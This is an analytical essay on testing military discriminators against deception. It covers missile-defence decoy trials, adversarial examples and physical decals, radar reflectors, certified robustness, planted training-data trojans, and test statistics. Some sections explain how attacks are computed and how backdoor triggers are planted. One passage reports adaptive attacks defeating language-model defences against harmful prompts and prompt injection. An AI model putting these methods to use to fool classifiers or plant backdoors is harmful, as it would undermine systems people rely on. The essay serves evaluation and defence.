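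These scientists also called the software fragile, because its performance could fall sharply if the real objects did not match the reference data. That warning matters more for deception than their favourable verdict, because an attacker would try to cause such a mismatch.

GAO concluded that the scientists had neither proved nor disproved TRW's claim. GAO lacked the resources to repeat the analysis, so the claim was still not independently verified. GAO found no fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*, and the Justice Department had decided in 1999 not to join Schwartz's lawsuit. The Pentagon and the contractors called GAO's findings irrelevant because the Pentagon had since chosen a different kill vehicle, made by Raytheon. That objection is fair for TRW's software, but engineers also gave the Raytheon kill vehicle advance descriptions of the objects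 in its tests.

Mike Munn, a former chief scientist for missile defence at Lockheed, told GAO that a warhead and decoys in space probably look different in infrared light. He thought reliable discrimination depended on predicting those differences accurately. Even if TRW was right that the nine objects could be told apart, its own side had built them, and an attacker would not supply predictions of how its warhead and decoys would look.

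### Twenty attempts to hit a warhead

*Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (Lewis and Grego, 2021) lists 19 attempts to hit a mock warhead between 1999 and 2019. A twentieth followed in December 2023. The American Physical Society counts 11 of the 20 as successes. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) lists 12 successes in 19 attempts up to 2019, and American Machinist's *US Missile Defense Reports Successful Missile Intercept* (2023) described the 2023 test as the thirteenth success.

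The counts differ partly because of a 2006 test in which the kill vehicle struck the target a glancing blow. The Pentagon's test director scored it "a hit, but not a kill", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*. The agency counts that test as a success, and apparently counts the two interceptors it fired in the 2019 test separately.

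The table covers the 11 undisputed successes. The brightness figures are Wright's estimates, based partly on measurements from the 1997 flight.

| Successful test | Decoys | Infrared brightness compared with the warhead |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | One 2.2-metre balloon | About 6 times as bright |
| July and December 2001 | One 1.7-metre balloon | More than 3 times as bright |
| March and October 2002 | One large balloon, two 0.6-metre balloons | Large: about 3 times as bright; small: a third to a half as bright |
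| September 2007 | None | |
| December 2008 | Balloons failed to deploy | |
| June 2014 | Two balloons | No figure published |
| May 2017 | Probably one small balloon | Much dimmer |
| March 2019 | Possibly one | No figure published |
| December 2023 | Undisclosed countermeasures | No figure published |

The overall success rate of 55% provides almost no evidence of how well the system recognises decoys, because the Missile Defense Agency attributes the failures to other causes: two interceptors failed to launch, three kill vehicles did not separate from their rockets, and others had cooling, sensor or guidance problems. In all seven successful tests in which balloons were probably or certainly present, the kill vehicle hit the warhead.

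In the five successful tests up to 2002, the kill vehicle faced at least two, three, three, four and four objects, including the warhead. Choosing at random would have given it at most a 1 in 288 chance (2 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4) of picking the warhead all five times, so luck does not explain the results. The tests therefore show that the software can sort objects that match the descriptions it works from.

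However, the task was easy. Software that accepted only objects close to the warhead's expected brightness could have rejected every balloon in those five tests. In the 1999 test, the sensor first detected only the balloon, and the software identified it from its expected appearance without comparing it with the warhead. The Missile Defense Agency rated the discrimination task in the 2014 test near the minimum level of difficulty.

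An accident during a test in July 2000 showed how much the system relied on advance information. The decoy balloon did not inflate properly, and General Ronald Kadish, who ran the missile defence programme, said on camera, "This presents a problem for the system that we didn't expect." The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its rocket, so the test did not show whether a misshapen balloon would have fooled it.

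Other conditions helped the defence. The American Physical Society says that in every successful test the planners chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. Wright infers that in July 2001 the planners released the objects almost in line with the approaching kill vehicle, which kept all of them in view. In 2017 they spun the warhead to hold it steady. A tumbling warhead would flicker and be harder to hit.

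### Why the decoys were easy

The programme had planned to use all nine objects from the 1997 flight in its first two intercept tests, but it used only the warhead and one large balloon. According to Wright, it left out some of the decoys because the sensor flights of 1997 and 1998 had shown that the kill vehicle could not distinguish them from the warhead.

Programme officials told GAO that they had followed the advice of an expert panel led by Larry Welch, a retired general. The panel thought that hitting a warhead at several kilometres a second was hard enough, and that engineers should show they could do it before adding decoys. Raytheon disagreed and wanted to keep all nine objects, partly because removing objects meant revising its software. Boeing and TRW proposed four objects, and warned that more decoys would make it more likely that one would deploy wrongly.

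The panel's advice was reasonable for the first few flights, and the many mechanical failures that followed support it. The advice does much less to justify using easily recognised decoys in 2014 and 2017, after the Pentagon had fielded the system.

The Missile Defense Agency says that these tests, which cost $200 million to $300 million each, also show potential adversaries that their missiles can be stopped. A visible failure would undermine that message, so the agency has a reason to avoid decoys that might fool the defence. This makes it hard to use the same flight to search seriously for weaknesses.

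### "Simple countermeasures"

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, gave its latest public assessment in *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a report on fiscal year 2025. DOT&E judged that the system, with all its sensors working, has a demonstrated ability to defend the United States against "a small number of ballistic missile threats employing simple countermeasures". The report does not define "simple", and further details are in a classified report.

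DOT&E also reports that the Missile Defense Agency's models still lag behind new threats, and that its flight tests often demonstrate a particular new capability instead of imitating a real attack. Independent reviewers have accredited more of the models than before, but significant gaps remain. The agency stopped funding a digital simulation of the whole system in fiscal year 2024, and DOT&E says it cannot fully assess the system without one. The office lists no intercept attempt by this system in fiscal year 2025. In June 2025 a new radar in Alaska tracked a realistic target, but the interception was simulated.

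The American Physical Society's study group reached a harsher conclusion, that the system cannot be expected to cope reliably with more than the simplest attacks before about 2040. It found that no flight test up to 2021 had used complex countermeasures, which include tumbling warheads and more demanding decoys. The Missile Defense Agency disputed the first version of the study, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022).

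The two assessments differ less than they appear to, because the physicists accept that the system may stop one or a few missiles that use simple countermeasures. They disagree with the system's supporters mainly about whether North Korea would limit itself to such an attack.

Recent work has concentrated on problems other than telling warheads from decoys. The first large tests for Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield, were designed to check software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). A new interceptor is heading for a design review after an 18-month delay over its motor, according to Novelly's *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (2026). It will carry several kill vehicles, which lets defenders attack more objects but does not help them identify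 the warhead.

### How hard it is to build a good decoy

*Countermeasures*, a 2000 report by Andrew Sessler and colleagues for the Union of Concerned Scientists and MIT, argued that fairly simple devices could defeat the planned missile defence system. For example, a balloon of metal-coated plastic can imitate a warhead's radar echo and infrared brightness. An attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon and release similar empty balloons around it. This second method is especially difficult for software that relies on reference data, because accurate data on a bare warhead no longer helps.

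*Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that countermeasures are easier to describe than to build. Much of the relevant data is secret, so outside analysts rely on hypothetical designs, and Britain's own countermeasures programme, Chevaline, was slow and expensive. American tests lend the claim some support. Decoy balloons only partly inflated in tests in 1997 and 2000, and in a 2008 test the balloons failed to deploy.

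But a faulty decoy can still help the attacker. The scientists who reviewed TRW's software worried about objects that deployed in unexpected ways, and Kadish treated a faulty balloon as a problem for the defence. An attacker also does not have to test every countermeasure in flight. According to the American Physical Society, lookalike decoys might need flight tests, but balloons that enclose a warhead could probably be tested out of sight on the ground. American intelligence agencies judged in 1999 that new missile powers would probably have countermeasures by the time they flight-tested long-range missiles. CSIS gives good reason to doubt that every decoy would work, but no good reason to expect decoys six times as bright as the warhead.

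In 2012, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found serious faults in the existing system but thought a different design could do better. It said any practical midcourse defence would have to tell warheads from decoys. In that design, high-resolution radars and the kill vehicle's infrared sensor would observe the objects at the same time and share their data. The defenders would fire, check the result, and fire again if necessary.

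A decoy would then have to match the warhead's radar echo, heat and motion over a long period, which is harder than matching its brightness for a minute. The Pentagon chose smaller improvements instead. The American Physical Society says the system still lacks continuous coverage by such radars and has only a limited ability to combine their data with the kill vehicle's. The committee's case for the better design therefore rests on physics and engineering analysis, with no record of flight tests against good decoys.

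### Decoys chosen by someone trying to win

A successful trial is evidence that a discriminator can resist deception only if the person who chose the decoys was trying to defeat it and the designers did not know what the decoys would be when they finished the software. Success against decoys the designers already knew is still evidence that the discriminator can handle those decoys, and a failure reveals a weakness regardless of who chose the decoys.

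The decoy must be kept secret from the engineers, and the independent red team that designs it must be trying to defeat the discriminator. If the team shows the engineers an excellent decoy in advance, they can add it to the reference data. If the team keeps the decoy secret but isn't trying to defeat the discriminator, it may choose a balloon ten times as bright as the warhead, which the engineers wouldn't expect but which is too easy to distinguish from the warhead to be a useful test.

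None of the tests described in detail up to 2017 meets this standard, though the December 2023 test might. The War Zone's *This Is Exactly How The Latest Ballistic Missile Defense Test Worked* reported that the target used countermeasures but that nobody had disclosed what they were. Outsiders cannot tell whether the kill vehicle's designers knew what the countermeasures were.

In 2010 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, proposed giving government-sponsored laboratories and academic groups full inside knowledge of the programme so that they could review it critically and supply red-team challenges. Inside knowledge may give the red team an advantage that a real opponent lacks. If so, the discriminator's success in these tests is more convincing, but a failure may make the danger look greater than it is.

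The designers could give the red team a finished version of the software, and the red team could build decoys from materials available to the opponent. It could measure the decoys in a vacuum chamber, try many in simulation and fly only the most promising. Before the flight, both sides would agree which signals to analyse and what would count as an error, which would prevent a dispute like the one over the missing seconds in 1997.

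DOT&E has proposed "parametric" targets, whose features testers can vary methodically. Testers could use them to run a boundary search on brightness, with a balloon six times as bright as the warhead, then three times, then one and a half times. This would measure the discriminator's margin, which a single contest cannot do. The designers may know about these variations, because the test does not depend on surprise. The red team can then look for a kind of deception that the measurements leave out.

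A secret decoy can be used for only one surprise trial, because the engineers will add it to the reference data after the flight. Each later trial needs a new decoy, and at more than $200 million a flight, even a willing agency could afford few such trials.

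## Attacks on trained image and radar classifiers

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a detector against surprise deceptions at far lower cost than any missile defence flight. Its Squad X programme had built the detector to spot people approaching a squad, and Marines had spent six days walking around in front of it to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch the robot carrying the detector, which detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, heard the story from Phil Root of DARPA and included it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it.

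The story supports only the claim that people with no access to the software defeated a trained detector within a day by moving in ways it had not been trained on. It gives no general error rate, because Root described one system on one day. All the errors were misses, and nobody tried to make the detector mistake a box for a person, although false positives also happen. In October 2020 a military sensor company showed a video in which its targeting software marked a man in a car park and a tree as identical targets, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*.

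Scharre told Task & Purpose that the Marines' success did not show what AI could do by 2023. Developers could probably have fixed these failures by adding boxes and somersaults to the training data, but the next squad would have tried something else. Scharre later told 80,000 Hours that even if a system works well in testing, "we don't know what the enemy is going to do".

### Searching for an input that fools the classifier

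The Marines relied on guesswork, but an opponent with a copy of the software can use a computer to search for its weaknesses. Engineers train a classifier by adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are on labelled pictures. An attacker adjusts the picture instead of the weights, to increase the loss. An adversarial example is an input altered in this way until the classifier gets it wrong.

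For a picture *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that makes the loss as large as possible within a size limit *ε*:

maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), where the size of *δ* is at most *ε*

The limit might be that no pixel changes by more than 3% of the brightness range, so that a person would hardly notice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method. The attacker calculates the direction of change that raises the loss fastest (the gradient), takes a small step that way, trims any change over the limit, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times.

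Tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier because their effects add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every pixel by 1% of the brightness range, always in the direction that lowers the total, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01, a hundredth as much, though both pictures look untouched. Neural networks are more complicated, but small changes can add up in them too. A discriminator that works well despite random sensor noise may therefore still fail against a deliberate change no larger than the noise.

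How an attacker searches depends on his access to the model. With "white-box" access, he has the weights and can calculate the gradient directly. An attacker with "black-box" access can only submit inputs and see the scores, or just the final answer, so he has to find a good direction by trial and error. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) sets out these levels of access. An opponent on a battlefield may have less access than any of them, since he sees only whether the weapon attacked.

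An opponent who cannot query the discriminator can develop an attack on a similar model of his own, and the attack sometimes transfers. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier work in which patterns made for one of two common detectors worked poorly on the other, but patterns made for either worked well on a third group of detectors. Keeping the model secret therefore makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. Du and colleagues add that an opponent may know the model fully if the developers took it from open-source code, or if he can reverse-engineer a copy. He could get that copy from a drone that crashed without exploding.

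### From a computer file to the roof of a car

An attacker can change individual pixels only if he has access to the picture after the camera has taken it. An attacker who can only alter the vehicle has to print or paint a pattern on it, and he does not know the height, angle or lighting at which the drone will see it. He can optimise the pattern for its average effect over many simulated views, but this makes it weaker in each view.

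In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), Shrestha, Mahima and Perera measured this loss of strength in simulated drone pictures of vehicles with a two-metre decal on the roof. They attacked software that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. When they made a separate decal for each of 24 pictures, the attack succeeded on all 24. A single printable decal that had to work on every vehicle, from every height and in every position, succeeded on ten.

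Du and colleagues showed outdoors that printed patterns can lower an aerial detector's scores. They trained a detector on overhead pictures of cars, optimised patterns against it with white-box access, and printed them on paper. Some were sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for a car's roof, and others were 3.2-metre strips laid on the ground around it. They filmed three cars, in a side street from a building at a height of 40 metres and in a car park from a drone at 60 metres. With the patterns in place, the detector's average score for a car fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level, depending on the car, the light and the pattern. The strips lowered scores more than the roof patterns in computer tests, but less outdoors.

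With a detection threshold of 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 would still be detected if its score fell to 75% of its usual value (0.68), but not if it fell to 20% (0.18). The experimenters also optimised the patterns on photographs of the same street and car park, an advantage that an opponent on the move would lack.

Another weakness is that the outdoor trials compared patterned cars only with bare ones. In computer tests, random patterns alone cut the scores by 22% to 51%, compared with 71% to 88% for the optimised patterns that the team later printed. Part of the outdoor effect may therefore have come from covering the car. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found a similar difference in computer tests. Average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, fell from 56% to between 6% and 11% with optimised patterns,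 and to between 20% and 40% with random ones. Their outdoor figures are those Du and colleagues had already published, so the two papers contain only one outdoor experiment.

Shrestha and colleagues compared every result with a control decal of the same size. Against four detectors, which draw a box around each vehicle, the optimised decal did at most 2.6 percentage points better than the control. It did much better against some models that mark vehicle pixels, but only when the camera was close and overhead. Against one such model, the attack succeeded in 69% of cases at heights of 19 to 30 metres and in under 4% at 50 to 63 metres, where each pixel covers more ground and fine detail averages out. It never succeeded when the camera was more than 60 degrees off the vertical.

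They then printed and photographed decals but detected no effect. The test was too small to rule out the 12% success rate predicted in simulation, because the result was compatible with a true rate of up to 13%.

Other researchers have also found that attacks that work digitally are hard to reproduce in the field. According to Shrestha and colleagues, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) concluded that physical patch attacks were much harder to carry out than earlier work had suggested. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) notes that existing methods often struggle with changes in light and viewing angle. But *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) attributes the poor results of earlier vehicle camouflage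 partly to unrealistic training images, and reports good results in the physical world after making them more realistic. A low success rate for today's printed patterns is therefore weak evidence about the patterns a discriminator will face five years after its approval.

In these overhead experiments, researchers tried to hide vehicles, which causes misses. The results provide little evidence of how easily an opponent could make a bus look like a launcher. Evidence about making one object look like another comes mainly from other settings. Popular Science reports that researchers used tape, with no optimisation, to make the 3 on a 35 mph speed limit sign look more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85.

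### Reflectors and radar images

Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes that a moving radar collects along its path into a picture of the ground. People find these pictures hard to read, so they depend more on software, and an attacker has less need to make a deception look natural. Paint has little effect on radar, but a corner reflector, made of metal plates set at right angles, sends the pulse straight back and appears as a bright spot. Armies have long used reflectors as decoys, but calculating where to put them so that a particular classifier makes errors is new.

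In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack on a tank. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker knew the radar's direction and could point the reflectors at it, which an opponent usually could not do. Lemeire and colleagues modelled how each reflector's echo changes with direction and searched for positions that worked over a range of directions. With four reflectors on and around the target and full knowledge of the classifier, they fooled it 69.1% of the time.

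That figure comes from a simulation, and Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had physically demonstrated such an attack on a radar classifier. Wet ground, a badly levelled reflector or a nearby fence could weaken the attack. An opponent might also interfere with the radar signal electronically. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, designed their attack to match what a jammer could do, but describe its physical use only as a possibility. The radar results are a good reason to put reflectors on the test range, but they do not show how often the deception would work there.

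### Why published defences looked stronger than they were

Researchers have proposed many defences for classifiers, such as cleaning up each image before classifying it, adding randomness, or training a second model to detect altered inputs. Many of these looked strong when published but failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains one common reason why a defence can seem stronger than it is. Some defences make the gradient useless, for instance by adding a step whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly. The usual attack, which follows the gradient, then fails, although images that fool the classifier still exist. When the researchers used a smooth approximation of that step to calculate the gradient, the attack worked again. Of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning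 conference that year, seven relied on this effect. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partly.

Developers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. By 2020 nearly all of them did this, but Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all 13 of the recent defences they examined, using only well-known tools. Many developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

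The same thing happened with language models. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences against prompts that make a model produce harmful material or obey a stranger's instructions. The original papers reported near-zero attack success for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences let through as few as 1% of attacks from a fixed list, but more than 95% once a program could revise its attempts. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study in which attacks bypassed all eight defences tested. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces the pattern to 2017, when Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods of detecting altered pictures.

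| Study | Type of system | Defences examined | Defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Image classifiers | 10 | 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Image classifiers | 9 | 6 fully, 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Mainly image classifiers | 13 | 13 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Language models | 12 | 12 |

The attackers chose which defences to examine, so the table is not a random sample, and "broken" often means that accuracy fell well below the claim, not that it fell to zero. The attackers also had advantages that an army in the field might lack, such as full access to the model or unlimited attempts, though an army with a captured copy would have both. The record is strong evidence that a good score on a fixed set of attacks does not imply a good score against an adaptive opponent. A discriminator that rejects every decoy in a standard collection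 has passed the same kind of test as the defences in this table.

### Checking the attacker

An attack can fail because the classifier is strong or because the attacker is weak. Shrestha and colleagues tested one network that seemed almost immune at first. The decal succeeded in 0.5% of cases, hardly more than the control. They then noticed that the search had been getting worse as it ran. After they fixed it, the success rate rose to 5.9%, compared with 0.3% for the control. If they had stopped earlier, they could have credited the network's design with robustness it did not have.

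Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack is faulty. One is that it sometimes fails even when the attacker may change the picture without limit, since he could then turn it into a picture of something else. Others are that allowing larger changes does not make the attack succeed more often, and that random guessing finds errors that a guided search missed. A red team for a target discriminator could run the same checks and report the results.

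A red team also needs both people and programs. According to Nasr and colleagues, simple algorithms are better than people at attacking image classifiers, but people are still better at attacking language models. In their online contest with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, including those where all the fixed attacks failed. A target discriminator has to withstand both computed patterns and tricks like the Marines' cardboard box.

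### What has held up, and how far

The defence with the best record is adversarial training, in which engineers generate attacks during training and teach the classifier to label the altered inputs correctly. Researchers commonly measure it on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. An ordinary network labels about 95% of the unaltered pictures correctly. Athalye and colleagues found that a network with adversarial training still labelled 47% correctly when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 3% of the brightness range. By 2024, larger networks and much more training data had raised the best figure at about the same limit to roughly 74%.

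That is real progress, but the classifier still gets a quarter of the pictures wrong after changes that a person would barely see. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* adds that adversarial training becomes harder with larger models, tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures, and does not carry over from one kind of attack to another. There is therefore little reason to expect that training against small pixel changes will protect a classifier against nets, reflectors or inflatable vehicles.

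Published evidence does not establish that large vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, are harder to fool because they know more about the world. In an experiment that Popular Science describes, researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP, an early model of this type, classified it as an iPod. CLIP's ability to read had given attackers another way to deceive it. In the roof-decal simulations, the decal also worked on a model that takes its instructions as text, although Shrestha and colleagues had optimised it against different software. As of 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* found no satisfactory defence for deployed models that handle both pictures and text. But none of these studies tested a current vision-language model and a conventional detector on the same printed objects, so it is still unknown which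 resists physical deception better.

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme sought defences that would work against broad classes of attack, but its most lasting public products were tools for testing. They include Armory, a program that runs attacks against a defence and scores the outcome; additions to an open-source library of attacks and defences; and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patterns in real places. The Pentagon's AI office later took over some of the tools. The tools make it easier to repeat a test and to compare defences fairly. However, the photographs are a fixed set of attacks, so developers can train against them.

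Military users still lack their own public robustness benchmark. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, lists adversarial testing as a task for 2026 and 2027 and an open robustness benchmark for defence AI as a task for 2027 to 2029.

### What a proof of robustness covers

Some researchers have tried to end the cycle of new attacks and new defences by developing certified defences. These come with a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer for a given picture.

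Randomised smoothing can provide such a proof for almost any classifier. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. A small change to the original picture shifts the whole collection of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority. Let *σ* be the strength of the noise, measured as its standard deviation on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and let *p* be the share of all possible noisy copies that the classifier would call a launcher. If *p* is more than half, the answer stays the same for every change smaller than the radius

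*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 99%, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58. In practice the system estimates *p* from a sample of copies, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

In this formula, the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the brightness values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values, so a change of size 0.58 spread evenly over them alters each by 0.0015, less than half of one step in an ordinary image file. A roof decal that covers 50 by 40 pixels and alters each of its 6,000 values by 0.3 has a size of 0.3 × √6,000, or about 23, which is 40 times the radius. Stronger noise would widen the radius if *p* stayed the same, but it also obscures the vehicle, so *p* falls. *Laundering AI Authority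 with Adversarial Examples* notes that the certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see, and that the method takes a lot of computing.

Patch certificates suit printed patterns better, because they cover any change within a small area. One method classifies many narrow strips of the picture separately and takes a majority vote. Suppose there are 100 strips, and a patch of the permitted size can touch at most 12 of them. If 70 strips vote for a launcher and 30 for a lorry, an attacker who flips all 12 can only narrow the result to 58 against 42, so no pattern on a patch of that size can change the answer. The proof no longer holds if the patch is larger than assumed, and a roof decal can easily cover much of a vehicle that is only a few dozen pixels long.

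Neither proof helps much against an inflatable tank. The tank changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, so a certificate for a picture of the empty field does not cover it. A picture of the inflatable can also receive its own certificate. If the classifier calls 99% of the picture's noisy copies a tank, the proof guarantees that small changes will not alter that wrong answer. A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct, and attackers have exploited this. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the Shadow Attack on certified defences. The attack made changes that were too large for the original certificate to cover but still hard for a person to notice, so the altered picture could receive a certificate for the wrong label.

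A certificate is still useful for the deception it covers. If a proof rules out successful attacks using stickers below a certain size, the red team can test nets, heaters and dummy vehicles instead.

### Triggers planted during training

An opponent may also be able to interfere with the discriminator's training. If someone adds pictures of launchers with a particular mark on the roof to the training data and labels them "lorry", the classifier may learn to associate the mark with lorries. This is a trojan, or backdoor, and the mark is its trigger. The classifier performs normally on launchers without the mark, so a test on 10,000 ordinary pictures would not reveal the problem. Red-team searches may also miss it unless they happen to try something close to the trigger.

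IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, studied this threat in its TrojAI programme, which started work in 2020. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that it concentrated on inspecting finished models because organisations often get models or data from others and cannot check how they were made. Armed forces that buy a discriminator from a contractor may be in this position, particularly if the contractor started from a public model.

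Two methods of detecting trojans emerged. Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical anomalies without running the model on any images. It is quick and works best on small models when testers have similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a trojan are too faint. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would make the model misbehave. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful in the programme's contests, especially as the models grew. A detector that worked for one type of AI often failed on another, so its success on image classifiers would not justify trusting it on radar software.

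The programme also found that models can acquire similar weaknesses without a saboteur. If nearly all the cows in a classifier's training pictures stand on grass, it may come to rely on the grass to identify them. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural" trojans and warn that attackers could exploit them. In war, an army might encourage one by hiding all its launchers under the same type of net for a year. If the other side trains its software on combat pictures, the software may learn to identify launchers by the net. The army could then move the nets from its launchers to civilian lorries.

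Nobody yet knows how to remove a trojan with certainty while keeping the model's normal performance, even after finding its trigger. The treatments that the programme tried reduced the danger but could leave some of the weakness. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend checking the origin of data and models, as well as red-team testing and monitoring. For a weapon, checking the origin means keeping a record of who supplied and who labelled each batch of training pictures, which is much easier to keep from the start than to reconstruct after a failure.

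## How many trials a low error rate requires

A discriminator with a planted trigger can pass a test on 10,000 ordinary pictures, but the test is still evidence of how well it performs on ordinary pictures. Statisticians can calculate how strong that evidence is if test conditions match use. This requires that testers draw each trial at random from the operational profile (how often each situation occurs in use), that the error rate stay constant, and that the result of one trial not affect the next.

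### What a clean record rules out

Let *p* be the chance of an error in a single trial. The chance of completing *n* trials without any error is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a discriminator with error rate *p* would be very unlikely to produce such a long clean record, the record is good evidence that the true rate is lower. Testers often settle for a 5% risk of being misled, which they call 95% confidence. If *a* is that risk, they need

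(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *a*, which is the same as *n* ≥ ln(*a*) / ln(1 − *p*)

To rule out an error rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, a discriminator must complete 299 trials without an error. If its error rate were 1 in 100, the chance of it doing so would be 0.99^299, which is just under 0.05. For any low error rate *p*, the number of trials required is about 3/*p*. If the discriminator makes one error, the number required rises by more than half.

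| Error rate to rule out | Trials with no errors | Trials with one error | Trials with two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

A confidence level of 95% means only that a discriminator with an error rate of *p* or more would fail the test at least 95% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that a discriminator that passes is good. If a contractor submits only bad discriminators, for example, every one that passes is bad.

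To show that no more than one attack in 200 strikes a civilian vehicle, testers need 598 attacks that strike none. Objects that the discriminator sees but does not attack don't count toward that total. In the earlier search example, it flagged about 58 objects for attack per search, so testers would have to repeat the search about ten times.

A test with no errors gives only an upper limit on the error rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compared two versions of a small language model, one of them trained further to write secure code. In 2,000 runs each, typically neither version made the mistake they were looking for. Both error rates were therefore probably below 0.15%, but the test could not show whether the extra training had helped, and it took a few hundred thousand runs to find out.

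Good systems can also fail short tests. A discriminator that errs once in 1,000 trials has a tenth of the error rate allowed by a requirement of 1 in 100, yet it has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 299 trials. If the testers plan 473 trials and allow one error, it will pass 92% of the time instead of 74%. They have to choose the plan in advance, because extending a test after an error makes it easier to pass. If they plan 299 trials but continue to 473 whenever they see one error, a discriminator with an error rate of 1 in 100 will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

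Engineers who see an error usually change the software. The testers then have to start counting trials again, unless they have a good argument that the old trials still apply to the new version.

### Fifty combinations at once

The earlier range-test example had 50 combinations of target, deception method and weather. To show an error rate below 1 in 100 in each combination, testers need 299 error-free trials per combination, or 14,950 in total. At 40 passes a day, that would take more than a year.

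This gives 95% confidence for each combination on its own, but not for all 50 together. If ten of the combinations really have an error rate of 1 in 100, each has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% risk equally among the 50 combinations, so each gets 0.1%. Each combination then needs 688 trials without an error, and the whole programme needs 34,400.

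If only the average error rate in use matters, 299 trials drawn from the operational profile are enough. But a discriminator can have a low average error rate and still always fail under one combination of conditions. If that combination makes up 0.5% of encounters, the discriminator will pass a 299-trial test 22% of the time, and the claim that its overall error rate is below 1% will be true. However, an opponent who can choose that combination could make the discriminator fail every time.

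### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of how little testing can prove about very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

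*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

By this rule, a discriminator that has completed 3,000 trials without an error has a 75% chance of completing the next 1,000 without one, and a 50% chance of completing the next 3,000. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before expecting even odds of another billion. If the goal is a million hours and there is time to test for only 1,000, the observer has to believe practically from the start that the system will reach the goal.

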